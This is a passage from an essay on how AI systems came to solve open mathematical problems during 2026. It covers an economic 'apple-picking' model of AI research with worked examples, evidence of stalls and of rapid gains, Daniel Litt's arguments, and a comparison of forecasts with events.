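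These cases are a biased sample, because a proof that nobody uses attracts no attention. A fair test would be to follow every result in the October release for several years, compare them with human proofs of similar problems, and record whether people or AI systems did the later work. If AI systems build on one another's proofs and no person can explain the results, the number of solved problems will keep growing while human understanding does not. Aaronson mentions that people who are happy to do so could leave the understanding to AI as well, but the signatories of the letter would not call that progress.

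## What the pattern says about the growth of AI ability

In early 2026 AI was solving mostly minor problems, and by late November it had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This change may have come in steps, with each new model solving the problems within its reach and then running out. Or the reach of AI may have risen so fast that no model had time to run out of problems. If the first explanation is right, progress would stop soon after new models stopped arriving.

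### The apple-picking model

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the first account. It compares an AI agent to a robot that picks apples alongside a person. The robot is cheaper to run but can reach only the lower branches. The paper is mainly about AI research, where each apple is a possible improvement to an algorithm, but it also cites Tao's remarks on the Erdős problems. The model carries over to mathematics if each apple is an open problem.

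The share of apples left on the tree is

λ·exp(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·exp(−r_H·x_H)

- λ is the share of all the apples that AI can reach.
- x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on human and AI effort.
- r_H and r_A are the rates at which that spending finds unpicked apples.
- exp(−y) means e⁻ʸ, which falls from 1 towards 0 as y grows.

The first term counts the low apples, which both people and AI can pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only people can pick. The exponentials appear because each small amount of effort yields a fixed fraction of the apples still within reach, so the same effort yields fewer and fewer.

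Suppose that AI can reach 30% of the apples (λ = 0.3), that r_H·x_H = 0.5 and that r_A·x_A = 3. Human effort alone would leave exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.607 of the apples. With the AI effort added, the share left is

0.3 × exp(−3.5) + 0.7 × exp(−0.5) ≈ 0.009 + 0.425 = 0.434

| λ | AI effort, r_A·x_A | Share left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.607 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.434 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.425 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.261 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.244 |

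Doubling the AI effort removes less than 0.01 more, because almost all the remaining apples are too high to reach. With the original effort, a stronger AI with λ = 0.6 would leave only 0.261, which is 0.346 below the human-only level instead of 0.173. Doubling its effort would remove another 0.017. Under this model, each new AI system therefore solves a batch of problems and then few more.

It also predicts that people will stop spending on AI before it has found everything it can reach. If a dollar of AI effort finds low apples ten times as fast as a dollar of human effort, and λ is 0.3, the best plan is to spend on AI until it has picked about 74% of the low apples that people left, after which the next dollar does more good if it pays a person. A quiet period on a list of problems may therefore mean that people stopped trying AI on them, even though it could still have solved some.

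### What a count leaves open

We can't tell from the number of solved problems how close AI is to its limit. In the example, a model with λ = 0.3 and an effort of 3 leaves 0.434 of the apples, and so does a model with λ = 0.6 and an effort of 0.645. But doubling the effort lowers the share left to 0.425 for the first model and 0.343 for the second. Somebody who sees only the solved problems can't tell these cases apart without more attempts.

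This matters for the events of 2026 because effort and ability were both increasing. Alpöge's success with Claude Fable on five of OpenAI's ten August problems suggests that an existing model could solve them and that nobody had tried hard enough. OpenAI had put the cost of its August results at about $200 each. The Navier–Stokes result took far more effort. About 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, which is about a century of work for one agent. The estimated cost was at least $10 million, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), which also reported the number of agents and hours.

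In the simple model, money spent on a problem beyond the AI's ability is wasted. Either Navier–Stokes was within the AI's ability but needed a very long search, or a large enough budget increases that ability. Nobody has published failed attempts at smaller budgets that could show which explanation is right.

Cunningham and Shetty call an apple low if an agent can pick it, regardless of how difficult people think it is. Applying this definition after the fact makes their model impossible to refute, because every problem that AI solves counts as low. Testing the model would require a list of problems fixed in advance and a record of an AI system's attempts at them.

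### Evidence of stalls

In early 2026 Tao described a stall, in remarks quoted by Cunningham and Shetty. AI had helped to solve about fifty Erdős problems, about six hundred were left, and people were still "chipping away at one or two". Tao compared the tools to machines that can jump two metres, higher than any person, and that people had set loose in a mountain range. After an exciting period, they had reached the tops of the lowest walls. He thought the next big advance in the models might let them reach a few more. In April Quanta Magazine still judged that no single AI result was a "world-beating breakthrough".

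Bloom's 68 conjectures are a better test. Four older AI systems solved none of them, which fits the model, although the list left out the significant problems that AI had already solved.

The repeated attempts with GPT-6 Astra are more informative. Spending about eleven times the cost of a single pass raised the number of solved conjectures only from two to five, so the model seems to have been near the limit of what it could solve. Weeks later OpenAI released results from a newer model, and 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions by the end of October, though people may have found some of them. Cunningham and Shetty predicted this pattern of a batch of solutions, a stall and then another batch.

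The little-studied conjectures about integer sequences don't fit as well, because the share solved kept rising with the budget and showed no clear plateau. The formula produces a sharp stall because it gives every reachable problem the same chance of being solved. If some take a hundred times as much searching as others, the curve flattens much more slowly.

### Evidence of a fast-rising reach

Mathematics overall shows no long stall after May. In July an AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture. Gowers said it was the first AI-solved problem outside his own field that he already knew about, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. In August Scientific American reported that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago", although Claude had made progress on a related problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis.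 What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that by 19 October AI had proved a weaker form of the hypothesis and human experts had worked through the argument. The full proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed a month later. Between May and November, the longest wait for a new record on VibeMathed's significance scale was 73 days.

Cunningham and Shetty had allowed for this. They expected overall progress to look smooth because companies release models quickly, human discoveries make new AI discoveries possible, and AI speeds up people's work. The two accounts are compatible because a particular model can stall on a particular list while AI as a whole keeps advancing, provided the next model arrives soon enough.

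The formula leaves out the second of those reasons. Its apples stay at the same height, but in mathematics one solution can bring another problem within reach. Litt described a problem he first tried in 2016 and solved in 2024, using an ingredient that nobody had until 2023. Alpöge said his approach to the Riemann hypothesis came from one of OpenAI's lesser October results. If AI solutions often help with other problems, the stalls should get shorter even when the models don't improve.

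One of Tao's early remarks is also out of date. He said the tools either succeeded or failed, and were very bad at making partial progress. By October, more than a third of the results in OpenAI's release were special cases or other partial progress, and the most important of them was a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis.

### Litt's case for uneven ability

Mathematical problems may not fit on a single scale of difficulty for AI. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, AI at the end of 2025 was better at mathematics than students but worse than professors. In a January podcast with Epoch AI, Litt argued that research ability has many dimensions, so a system could be extremely strong in some kinds of mathematics and still weak in others.

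He based this partly on a comparison with human mathematicians. Some are far more productive than he is, but he proves theorems that they probably couldn't prove in the same time, because he thinks differently. A model is like one more mathematician with its own strengths. Only a few leading models exist, and they tend to solve the same benchmark problems, so he expected them to solve a much narrower range of problems than thousands of people who think differently from one another.

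Litt also saw large differences between fields. The models were good at proving inequalities, where they could write code to look for counterexamples and probably had plenty of training data. In algebraic geometry, they mostly searched the literature for the statement or something close to it, then added one or two steps of reasoning. Some questions in that field are so abstract that no obvious program would help.

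Litt's deepest doubt was about how AI would handle unfamiliar objects. A mathematician who meets a new kind of space gradually develops intuitions by playing with it and working out examples. A model could read a paper about the space, but Litt thought that giving AI such intuitions would require training a new model, which costs far more than asking a person. He had also seen no sign of AI producing an interesting definition, a good new question or a theory.

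The claim about fields has not held up. The Jacobian conjecture belongs to algebraic geometry and the Riemann hypothesis to number theory, the two areas in which Litt had called the models weak. Another of his examples was the problem about the Mathieu group M₂₃, which he thought a large, well-funded effort would certainly solve. A small team solved it in August with help from AI.

Litt changed his mind quickly. In March 2025 he offered 3:1 odds against AI autonomously producing papers as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to human experts, by 2030. On the podcast he still put his chance of losing at about 25%, or a little higher. In February he wrote, "I now expect to lose this bet" (Marginal Revolution, *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, 2026). The bet set the cost at about $100,000 per paper, and OpenAI's October results probably cost less than a fifth of that per full solution,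 even with the failures included.

The claim that the models are similar has held up better. Anthropic's systems reproduced many of OpenAI's results, which suggests that the two companies' models have overlapping strengths, although people chose those problems knowing that AI could solve them. Litt's doubts about questions and definitions remain largely untested. People posed every problem on the lists, so the solutions can't show whether AI would have thought to pose them.

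Litt presumed that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would involve objects and theories that didn't yet exist, whereas the November proof seems to combine decades-old ideas. He was therefore wrong about what the problem required, but he may still be right that AI had not shown it could build a theory.

### Forecasts compared with events

Most forecasters expected famous problems to last much longer. The table gives predictions of when AI would solve a Millennium problem or help to solve one. The researchers' median is from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The Harmonic founders' prediction is from *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives Hassabis's remark and the medians from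 the institute's LEAP panel. The superforecasters on that panel are people with a record of very accurate predictions.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Harmonic's founders | People and AI together, by 2028 |
| December 2024 | More than 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 (median) |
| Early 2025 | Demis Hassabis | Perhaps a year and a half away |
| August–September 2025 | LEAP experts | 20.4% chance by 2030 (median) |
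| August–September 2025 | LEAP superforecasters | 20.5% chance by 2030 (median) |
| January 2026 | Litt | None solved autonomously within ten years |

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on 8 September 2026. Hassabis's prediction was off by about two months, though it was about his own company and a rival got the result first. Harmonic's founders were optimistic by the standards of 2024, but they still underestimated the pace of progress. They expected the Riemann hypothesis to remain unsolved until 2029, while Litt gave it a 15% chance of being proved within ten years. Litt's prediction about autonomous solutions proved wrong within eight months, if one accepts that the mathematicians who coordinated OpenAI's agents did not contribute as experts.

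*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an earlier and larger survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, had similar results. The 2,778 AI researchers surveyed in October 2023 forecast when AI could reach various milestones. For 33 of 39 tasks, the combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance within ten years. The few tasks they placed decades away included solving a Millennium problem and proving publishable theorems.

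Forecasts given as percentages are harder to judge than forecasts of dates. Something with a 20% chance happens one time in five, so one solution doesn't prove the LEAP panel's median forecast wrong. Dan Mayland, one of the panel's superforecasters, had put the chance by 2030 at 40%. A solution favours his forecast over the median by a factor of about two, which is modest evidence.

The panel's question also depended on the Clay Institute's rules. The institute requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mayland gave only a 2% chance by 2027 because of the wait. The institute cannot recognise a solution from September 2026 before the autumn of 2028. It took seven years to recognise Perelman's proof, and a similar delay now would run past 2030. By contrast, Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and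 very unsettling change’*, reported that mathematicians verified the Jacobian counterexample overnight. Some low forecasts may therefore have reflected the institute's slow process more than doubts about AI.

Rules of this kind also affect the Metaculus forecasting question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which requires an AI system to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. In June 2026 the median answer was December 2035, but only 17 people had answered, so it is weak evidence of what forecasters in general expect.

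Todd had put the chance of a solution by December 2027 at 7%, which he calls "woefully off". He says he expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need new insights. AI progress also stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024, but he had been unsure it would, so his earlier forecasts were often halfway between that trend and the slower one before it.

Some predictions were more accurate. In 2023 Tao expected AI to become a reliable co-author in mathematical research by 2026, and The Decoder judges that he was right. But he also speculated about an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2050, and being right about everyday assistance did not make him right about famous problems. Other forecasts were too optimistic. In early December, Naskręcki's prediction that 99% of current questions would have answers by the end of 2026 was far from coming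 true.

Nearly all the slow forecasts failed because of the same surprise, the rapid progress of 2026, so they are closer to one mistake than to six independent ones. They are a good reason to be more uncertain about the next few years, but not to move every future forecast earlier by the same amount.

### Mistaken inferences from solved problems

A person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis with an expert's help would usually be good at the rest of research too. Litt explained why this inference is less safe for AI. A person with limited knowledge has to discover an intermediate result and realise that it would help, while a model may have learned it from the literature. A problem that tests a person's reasoning can therefore test a model's knowledge instead. An Epoch AI researcher told him that models did worse on benchmark problems that needed more background or longer calculations,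 but that their scores showed no relation to how much creativity a problem needed.

The same caution applies to claims that AI will soon improve itself without people. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, this happens if each generation of AI improves the next by more than the previous generation improved it. The relevant advances are improvements to AI systems, and a proof about prime numbers is not one of them. Success in mathematics may indicate a general ability that also helps with AI research, but showing this requires evidence from AI research. METR's optimisation records showed no clear acceleration in August, a month after AI had settled the Jacobian conjecture.

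A few great successes don't establish AI's general success rate or show that it has solved the less famous problems. At the end of October, 51 of Bloom's 68 conjectures were still open, and three weeks later the Riemann hypothesis, which is far more famous than any of them, had a proof. AI evidently doesn't solve problems in order of fame or importance.

The early successes were mostly on minor problems, which reflected the models of the time and was not evidence of a permanent ceiling. In the formula, this pattern corresponds to a small λ, which a new model can raise. The rapid rise since then is equally poor evidence that no ceiling exists, because it covers only about half a year and a handful of models. A limit would show more clearly if a series of new models solved the same problems on a fixed list and added few others, even with larger budgets. The opposite had happened on Bloom's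 list by the end of October.
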